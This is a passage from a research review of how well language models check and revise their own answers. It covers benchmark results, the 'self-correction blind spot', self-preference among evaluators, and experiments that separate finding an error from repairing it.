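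They then removed parts of the prompt one after another, using 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. The model's first plans were correct about 56% of the time with every version of the prompt. With the full instructions but no examples, 79.5% of its final plans were correct. Removing the formal description of the rules lowered this to 74.4%, and removing the three-step procedure lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt only asked the model to verify the plan with a chain of thought, accuracy was 57.5%, barely higher than for the first plans. The model also stopped sooner with this prompt, making about 3,400 calls instead of 6,100, which suggests that it was accepting bad plans.

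Part of the improvement may have come from reasoning that the model could have done the first time. Bohnet and colleagues produced the first plans by showing the model 16 solved examples, and left chain-of-thought planning to future work. The method also needs a capable model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

### Newer models and a wider range of tasks

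Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected reviewing an answer to help. One task was satisfiability problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. One example has 19 variables and 40 clauses. The other tasks were BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. Each cell shows the scores before and after revision.

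| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
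| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers. Wordle scores run from 0 for a failure to 1 for a correct first guess, and Hangman scores are higher when the model makes fewer wrong guesses. In Codenames, one copy of the model gives a clue for three target words, and the score is the number of targets a second copy picks minus the number of its wrong picks. Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study, so "Gemini Pro" refers to both models.

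Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. These results are very different from those of 2023, but the tasks and prompts also differ.

Stav and colleagues found the largest gains in satisfiability, where revision removed an average of about 66% of a model's errors. The reduction ranged from 46% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had made only about seven errors. Revision made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the satisfiability problems, compared with up to 13.25% of questions on the other tests with right and wrong answers.

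Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard on how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they require. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning intensity. Models gained 13.4 points on a puzzle about who is lying and 12.7 on arithmetic with times and dates, but lost 4.3 points on movie recommendations and 3.4 on spotting sarcasm, two tasks rated low on both measures. The correlations are less consistent for individual models. Verifiability correlated significantly with the gain for three of the five, but not for Mistral Large or Gemini 3 Pro.

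When asked to check its answer in Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell. There is always another possible clue, and nothing in the game shows the model that its first one was good enough.

Revision did more harm in a larger survey of 29 open-weight models, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026). A second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It also lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong. Zhang also gave 11 models the same first answers with five different review instructions. Average accuracy on BoolQ fell with all five, but least with a neutral instruction. Prompts that pushed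 the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

The GSM8K results in this survey are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0%, but 17.4% is very low, since GPT-3.5 solved three quarters of these problems in 2023. Qwen2.5 7B started at 21.7%, whereas Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured 88.7% for the instruction-tuned version with an ordinary chain of thought. Zhang's set-up apparently lowered the first-answer scores, and gains from such a low start are weak evidence about self-correction. Zhang could also check only two of the GSM8K results against the original records.

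### Error detection or extra computation

A second pass can help either because the model detects which answers are wrong and changes only those, or because it works through every problem again.

Mistral Large seems able to recognize which of its satisfiability solutions are correct. It solved only 35% of the formulas at first, so if it had just tried again with the same accuracy, it would probably have gotten many of those wrong. But when asked to check its answers, it kept 94% of the correct ones and fixed half of the others. Some formulas are easier than others, which would explain part of this result but probably not all of it.

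On Humanity's Last Exam, revision looks more like guessing again. The models other than Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 52% and 77% of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores still rose, because they had so many wrong answers that fixing 10% to 19% of them outweighed the losses.

The prompts are also consistent with the second explanation. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt required an answer in an exact short format, and only the revision prompt allowed step-by-step thinking. For satisfiability, only the revision prompt included instructions for checking the formula clause by clause. Stav and colleagues ensured that the revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but an invitation to reason can help without them. Their largest gain among the sub-tasks, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues. These puzzles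 rated highest for reasoning and only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, so extra reasoning is a likely explanation for the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both prompts called for step-by-step reasoning, the gains were between 1 and 7 points and only two were significant.

The prompts also presented the answer as a "proposed solution" or, in Wordle and Hangman, as a suggestion from another player. Huang and colleagues instead asked the model to review its own previous answer. This difference could matter if models judge other people's work more critically than their own.

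For mathematics, Mirzaei made the equal-compute comparison that Stav and colleagues left to future work. He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. He counted every token a method produced, including its critiques, and compared the method with a vote among as many independent answers as could be generated with the same number of tokens.

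Self-Refine did worse than voting in all six comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 88.7% against 92.3% on GSM8K and 66.7% against 73.0% on MATH-500. In five of the six comparisons, it was exactly as accurate as a single chain of thought, while using about five or six times as many tokens. A version of Reflexion that always ran three rounds also did worse than voting every time, by 10.1 points in the worst case. The original version lets the model decide whether to retry, and the smallest model never did, because it judged its first answer correct on every question.

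In another test, Mirzaei had the model pick the best of eight answers and compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model's choices were right 52.0% of the time, while the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. When the larger model's choice differed from the most common answer and one of the two was right, it was usually the most common answer. But the accuracy gap between the methods was smaller for larger models, so these results may not hold for frontier models.

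*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that the weakest model tested, Llama 3.2 3B, gained almost nothing from self-refinement, and that the strongest had little room to improve on GSM8K. Models in the middle improved only slightly for the extra tokens they used. *CoRefine* (2026) reports better results for a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising. On most of its tests, this method matched or beat a vote among 20 answers while using between a twelfth and half as many tokens. On one set of competition problems, it beat the vote by 11.7 points with nearly the same number of tokens. Revision may therefore be worth the extra tokens if the decision to stop is based on something more reliable than the model's written verdict.

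Voting also works only when correct answers match. A Blocksworld problem or a logical formula can have many correct solutions, and if each attempt finds a different one, no answer gets a majority. This may be why GPT-4's self-critique beat a vote among 15 plans in Blocksworld, by 55% to 42%. For satisfiability, it would be fairer to compare revision with having the model write several independent solutions, check each one and return the first that passes. If this worked as well as revision, the gains would come from checking alone, not from the critique.

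### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) argues that stronger models fix a smaller share of their mistakes. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and Li asked each model to verify and correct its wrong answers.

| | First accuracy | Errors | Errors corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
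| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

The intervals overlap, and DeepSeek-Chat would have matched GPT-3.5 if it had corrected three more problems. The evidence is stronger when the models had up to three rounds of checking and solving again. DeepSeek-Chat then corrected 20% of its errors, GPT-3.5 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%, and DeepSeek-Chat's interval no longer overlaps the others. But Li resubmitted only wrong answers, so the models could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and trying again could only help.

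Li suggests that strong models make "deeper" errors. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation slips, while DeepSeek-Chat classified 77% of its own as faults in logic or in understanding the problem. Human labels would be better evidence, because a model that can't identify why its answer is wrong may also misclassify the error. A simpler explanation is that the models had to correct errors on different sets of problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 30 of 500 problems wrong, and these were probably harder on average than the 168 that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

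Other results don't show a consistent relationship between a model's initial accuracy and the share of its errors it fixes. In the satisfiability test by Stav and colleagues, Mistral Large had the lowest initial accuracy and fixed the smallest share of its errors, about 50%, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest and fixed all of them. On the open-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Gemini 3 Pro fixed only 9% of its errors, while the weaker models fixed between 14% and 24%. A strong model's remaining errors may be much easier to fix when it can test the answer one clause at a time than when checking the answer means solving the problem again.

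## Why models accept their own wrong answers

A model that approves its own wrong answer may lack the knowledge to see the mistake. Or it may have the knowledge but not use it, because it judges its own text leniently or never checks it. Measuring accuracy after revision doesn't show which explanation is correct. Researchers have tried to separate them by keeping the error fixed and changing where it appears or which model judges it.

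### The same error in two places

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench uses matched pairs of prompts that place the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. One model objected and gave the right answer when the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its turn without correcting the error when the same statement appeared in its own reply.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

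$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On one set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B did so 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%. A value of zero means that the location makes no difference. The division is meant to remove missing knowledge from the result, because it compares the model only with what it can do when the error comes from someone else.

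The benchmark has three sets. The first contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each of 1,313 solutions to GSM8K problems and carried it through to a wrong answer. The third contains 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems in which other language models had made real mistakes. The table shows average accuracy in percent for 14 open models without reasoning training. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

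| | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K, inserted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder problems, other models' errors | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but the models differed greatly. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, corrected 0.4%. Most closed models don't let outsiders write the start of a reply, but Tsui could test two of Anthropic's and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer doesn't seem to explain the failures, since quadrupling it on the harder problems raised accuracy on errors in the model's reply by at most 3.4 points.

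Besides the apparent author, the two prompts differ in whether the model has to respond. It has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message, but after an error in its own reply it can stop, and nothing in the prompt asks it to look back. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the author from that of the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to the effect of "conversational role". The blind spot therefore measures how rarely a model goes back to correct itself without being asked. It can't fully explain the failures of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on GSM8K, because Huang and colleagues had asked those models to find problems in their answers.

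### Training data and the word "Wait"

Tsui looked for the cause in fine-tuning data by counting words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five collections of ordinary examples, the median example contained none of these words, and about 95% contained at most one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write or rate examples prefer polished answers, so ordinary examples rarely contain a mistake and its correction for a model to learn from. The counts probably overstate the difference, since reasoning traces tend to be much longer and words like "but" have many other uses.

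To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces from one of the two collections. The model's blind spot, averaged over the three sets, fell from 90% to 22%. It also shrank on the mathematics problems, although more than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources. The traces could have taught the model little mathematics, so it probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

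However, part of the reduction in the blind spot comes from a smaller denominator, the model's accuracy at correcting errors in the user's message. After fine-tuning, this accuracy fell on two of the three sets. On GSM8K it fell from 65% to 56%. If it had stayed at 65%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. The improvement is still large, because accuracy on errors in the model's own reply rose from 2% to 36%.

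Adding "Wait" required no training and reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the trivial questions, the models then corrected slightly more errors in their own replies than in the user's messages. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words identifies the error or explains how to fix it, so the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. But "Wait" hints that something is wrong, and because every item in the benchmark contains an error, the results can't show how often it would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

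Users can switch the reasoning stage of Qwen3 models on or off. With the same parameters in all three cases, Qwen3-32B corrected an error in its own reply and reached the right answer on an average of 4.5% of items without reasoning, 79.3% with "Wait" and 89.4% with reasoning. Reasoning models generally had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors in the user's message.

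Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each GSM8K item, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's own reply, then subtracted the first set from the second. The average difference gives a direction that represents conversational role. Tsui then subtracted this direction, at several strengths, from the activations of one layer while the model processed an error in its own reply. At strength 3, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. Subtracting the role direction at strength 5 raised accuracy to 31.4%, about half the 65.2% Llama achieved when the error was in the user's message.

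The direction also worked on the other two sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where the blind spot was already only 18%. The way these models represent conversational role therefore affects whether they correct an error. It can't be the only influence, because "Wait" greatly improved correction in both models but hardly moved the activations along this direction. The shift was equivalent to a strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen.

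### Errors the models had really made

Almost all of this evidence comes from errors that someone else wrote. Tsui also collected three small models' own uncorrected errors and put them in the user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases, but they should have corrected most of the errors if an error's location were the main obstacle.

| | Source of the errors | Number of errors | Corrected |
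|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProcessBench | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual questions | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Other mathematics problems | 138 | 4.3% |

Hard problems explain only part of this. When Tsui left out the two hardest sources in ProcessBench, the figures rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%, but the same Qwen2.5-7B had corrected 89.5% of the errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into GSM8K solutions. This is consistent with models tending to make their own mistakes mostly on problems they find hard.

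Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The remaining errors are ambiguous because the score counts only correct final answers, so it misses cases in which the model noticed the error but couldn't repair it. But in some of the successes, the model may have happened to solve the problem on a second attempt without finding the mistake. Changing the apparent source of an error led to a correct answer in roughly one case in ten or fewer. For small models working on their own errors, this is a much weaker effect than the 64.5% suggests. Tsui didn't run this test on larger models, which may behave differently.

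### When the model has to give a verdict

A model's own text can also affect its verdict when it is explicitly asked for one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code patches for real software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The model rated each patch either in the conversation where it had written the patch or in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message. The software's tests showed which patches worked.

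Khullar and colleagues measured how well ratings of GPT-5's patches separated working patches from failing ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. It was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The decline came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. The 0.99 score suggests that most of these failures were easy to recognize, so the size of the effect on subtler bugs is uncertain.

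When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the score stayed at 0.99 even when the patch appeared in Claude's own turn, so presenting another model's code as its own was not enough to bias the rating. Explicitly telling a model that it was the author also had little effect. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, models rated all the options before and after choosing one, and the rating of the chosen option rose.

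These results complicate the explanation based on conversational role. In Tsui's test, models usually failed to correct errors they hadn't written but that were placed in their replies. In the coding test by Khullar and colleagues, code that the model hadn't written received a normal rating when placed in its turn. The tasks differ, and Khullar and colleagues, unlike Tsui, always asked for a verdict. Much of the blind spot Tsui found may therefore come from not asking the model to check. A smaller bias remains when the model is asked, and in the coding test it depended on the model having written the text itself. More reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably remove this bias.

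### Checking one's own answers and those of other models

Lu and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks that included Sudoku, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The models verified their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, or solutions from other families. The main comparison covers the 21 models that were trained beyond the base stage.

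Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. More accurate solvers accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and their gain from self-verification was no higher. When they checked other families' solutions, they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than weaker solvers did and brought larger gains.

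Conversational role can't explain this pattern, because the prompt always told the verifier that it was a teacher grading a student's answer and asked for a verdict, whichever model had written the answer. Lu and colleagues therefore measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were on average. They used a separate network to convert each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists.

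Among 108 pairs of models from different families, more similar pairs had more false acceptances and less verifier gain. Among 24 pairs from the same family, false acceptances also rose with similarity, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, gave similar results.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward solutions that resemble the verifier's own. The verifier may prefer familiar reasoning or wording. But similar models probably also make the same mistakes on the same problems, and a verifier that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to reject it. Average similarity can't separate these two explanations.

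Differences between solvers may also inflate the advantage of verifying other families' answers. A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, and the few errors in them are likely to be subtle. Many of the solvers from other families are weaker, so checking their answers can produce a larger gain. Lu and colleagues averaged the results over all these solvers, so part of the larger gain probably reflects the solvers' lower accuracy.

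Post-training widened the gap between how well models verify their own answers and how well they verify those of other model families. Lu and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with the post-trained versions, whose developers had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. However, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers, and the gain from self-verification fell. The gain from verifying other families' answers increased, especially for Qwen3.

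Lu and colleagues suggest a rival explanation that requires no bias. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that checks its work while solving a problem has already removed many of the errors it can catch by the time it answers. The remaining errors have passed one check, so they will probably pass a second by the same model. Solutions from another family still contain errors that this model can catch.

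This would explain why reasoning models gain so little from checking their own answers and so much from checking those of other models. It would also explain the higher false acceptance rate, because a model that has removed its obvious errors has only the ones that look correct left to judge. The evidence is indirect, because a phrase such as "wait" doesn't prove that a real check took place, and the four families differ in many other ways. A stronger test would switch one model's checking during solving on and off and measure how much a second check adds in each case.

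### Whether models favor their own text

Other studies show a model two answers, one of them its own, and ask which is better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) did this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They found that models could recognize their own summaries, and that models better at this also preferred their own more strongly. But summaries have no answer key, so a model might have preferred its own because they were better.

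Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual questions and coding tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model had written each answer. The study measured how often a model was right to prefer its own answer, using pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On MATH-500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such a pair, that answer was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the best Llama model. On the other two tests, the figures for these models were between 81% and 89%.

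When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on the factual questions. Most of its self-preference can still be deserved, because it was seldom the one in error. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and chooses its own answer in 950 of these. If it also chooses its own answer in 34 of the 40 pairs in which it is wrong, 950 of the 984 choices it makes in its own favor (96.5%) are correct, although it has accepted 85% of its own errors.

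A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so choosing its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favoritism. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge model had given the worse answer, replaced that answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and measured how the judge's vote changed. A judge that is merely confused should vote for either bad answer about equally often, so voting for its own more often is evidence of self-preference.

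A replication of four earlier studies, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, replaced the judge's own answer as a control. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference remained. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for inferior summaries by other models.

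The effect is stronger in large models than the average suggests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the preference that remained after the control rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Across the mathematics, factual and coding tests, between 31% and 40% of the largest model's original self-preference remained. One of these figures is based on only 20 questions, because a strong model makes few errors. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a version in which the substitute answer had the same wrong result as the judge's own. The findings were similar but less precise, which suggests that the remaining preference is not due only to belief in a particular wrong result.

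Reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning chose them least often. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it for Qwen models and on MMLU. The earlier improvement may therefore have come largely from better judgment in general.

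Even a well-measured preference for a model's own answers is only indirect evidence about self-critique, because a model reviewing its own solution usually has no competing answer to compare it with. The preference could appear as a readiness to approve the solution, but a test that compares two answers can't establish that.

### Three causes of false acceptance

The first possible cause is missing knowledge. A model that doesn't know a fact or misunderstands a problem will accept the same error whether it appears in its own reply, a user's message or another model's work. This probably accounts for many of the errors that small models failed to correct when Tsui tested them on their own mistakes, although the test can't show exactly how many. It also fits the finding by Lu and colleagues that verification helped less with factual and scientific questions than with mathematics and logic puzzles,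 since checking a fact usually requires knowing it. A search engine or a better-informed model can supply a missing fact, unlike a new prompt.

With a shared bias, the model does check its answer and may have the knowledge it needs, but whatever made the wrong answer look right during solving still influences the verdict. GPT-5's higher ratings for its own failing patches are the clearest example here, since it recognized the same patches as failures in a new conversation. DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, likewise overrated its own proofs. A new conversation or a verifier from another model family may help with this kind of error. A bias shared by two similar models is hard to distinguish from a gap in what both know, because either would lead them to accept the same wrong solutions.

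The remaining cause is that the model never checks its answer, even though it has the knowledge and might judge the answer correctly. The effect of "Wait" on injected errors is strong evidence for this. The gift-bag problem may be an everyday example, since GPT-3.5 found the right number of bags after a second prompt. Training on examples of correction can make such prompts unnecessary.

This cause has probably become less important as developers have trained models to reason before answering. Asking such a model to check again does little to supply missing knowledge or correct a shared bias.

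## Finding an error and repairing it as distinct skills

A model that correctly rejects its own answer still has to find the mistake and write a better answer. It can fail at one step and succeed at the other, as in the gift-bag problem, where GPT-3.5 identified the wrong line as the mistake but still reached the correct answer of $24. When a revision fails, a score for the final answer, such as RealCritic's, doesn't show which step went wrong. Several experiments therefore use an answer key or human labels to do one step for the model, then measure how well it does the rest.

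### Finding the first wrong step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets (Dyck languages). At least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, except in the bracket task, where a program did most of the marking. The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes are not subtle.

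In one solution to a task that involved sorting four words, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" from its list in the fourth step, then put it back in the right place in its final answer. A critic has to identify the fourth step as the error even though the final answer is correct.

With each model's best prompt, GPT-4 correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of solutions, compared with 24.7% for PaLM 2 and 14.8% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy varied widely with the task and the prompt. When it reasoned about each step in turn, it was right on 90.7% of the shuffled-object solutions but only 10.3% of the logical deductions. Asking for only a yes or no on each step raised its accuracy on logical deductions to 67.7%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgment adds another chance of a false alarm. Consistent with this, the models approved fewer error-free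 solutions when the prompt called for more output.

A critic can correctly judge a solution to be wrong and still misplace the error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), giving critics the right answer cut the share of faulty solutions they missed from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share in which they named a step after the first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. By subtraction, they named the exact step about 26% of the time without the answer and 38% with it. A critic given the right answer may stop at the first value that looks wrong, even if an earlier mistake caused it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate errors even with a full reference solution in the prompt.

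### What a supplied location adds

Tyen and colleagues then used the human labels to test repair. Their program kept the steps before the mistake and had PaLM 2 rewrite the mistaken step with more randomness, trying up to eight times to get a step that differed from the original. PaLM 2 then finished the solution. As a control, the program restarted from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

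| | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

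Restarting from a random location fixed 29% to 59% as many wrong answers as restarting from the true location of the error. Some of the gain therefore comes from giving the model another attempt, and the rest from restarting in the right place. Comparing these results with restarting from the first step, which would also remove the error, would show more precisely how much knowing the location helps.

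This probably does not count as skill at repair. PaLM 2 continued a correct partial solution, without a critique or any indication in its prompt that it had made a mistake. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes only the abilities the model needed for its first attempt. Even with this help, the model fixed fewer than half of its wrong answers on every task.

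The right answers that restarting broke also matter, although most tasks had only 45 right answers, so 11.1% is five solutions. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on shuffled objects, restarting from the true error location would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated an imperfect error finder, which on most tasks had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time for the gains to exceed the losses; GPT-4 was right 52.9% of the time. A small classifier, tested on each task after training on the other four, beat PaLM 2's own error finding on four of the five tasks, but its best result was 37.7%.

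### Models that locate their own errors

Samanta and colleagues had each model find its own errors. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote its solutions one step at a time, and the researchers used an answer key to pick out the ones that were wrong. The model then read the numbered steps of each wrong solution and named the first one that didn't follow from the problem and the earlier steps. The program deleted everything from that step on, and the model continued from there.

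When solutions had numbered steps, between 36% and 90% of restarts were clean (began at or before the first error), depending on the model. When the same solutions appeared as continuous text and the model had to quote the faulty passage, the range was 17% to 67%. Always blaming the first step would guarantee a clean restart, but the larger models' choices clustered around the location of the first error. Three Claude models supplied the reference locations and all agreed in 68% of cases, so these figures are better for comparing the two formats than for measuring absolute accuracy. The models also corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions when the steps were numbered.

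Restarts that removed the error were 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as those that kept it. This doesn't isolate the effect of the location, because errors that are easy to find may also be easy to fix. Tyen and colleagues' random restarts are better evidence on that point. But the newer results weaken the general claim that models can't find their errors, though *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still treats this inability as the main constraint.

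Giving a model the wrong location for an error can make it less likely to fix the error than giving it no location. Li asked three older models to correct their wrong answers, with and without a hint taken from the model's own attempt to locate the error. The hint lowered the share of errors fixed from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 of its 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, although Li writes that hints hurt every model.

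The same experiment shows that a model can fix an error it doesn't detect. When asked whether its solution was correct, Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10.1% of its wrong answers, far fewer than it fixed when asked to correct them. It probably fixed many of them by solving the problems again. GPT-3.5 recognized 81.5% of its wrong answers but fixed only about a quarter. But Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so GPT-3.5 could also have scored high because it tends to reject any answer it is asked to check.

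### When good feedback doesn't help

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested repair largely separately from error detection. A solver attempted a problem, a second model with access to the correct answer wrote feedback, and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks ranged from multiplication to graduate-level science.

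Accuracy rose with better feedback. Telling a solver only that its answer was wrong helped least, and feedback from a stronger model helped most. But every solver leveled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback. The target for hexadecimal arithmetic was already lower because the feedback there was sometimes flawed.

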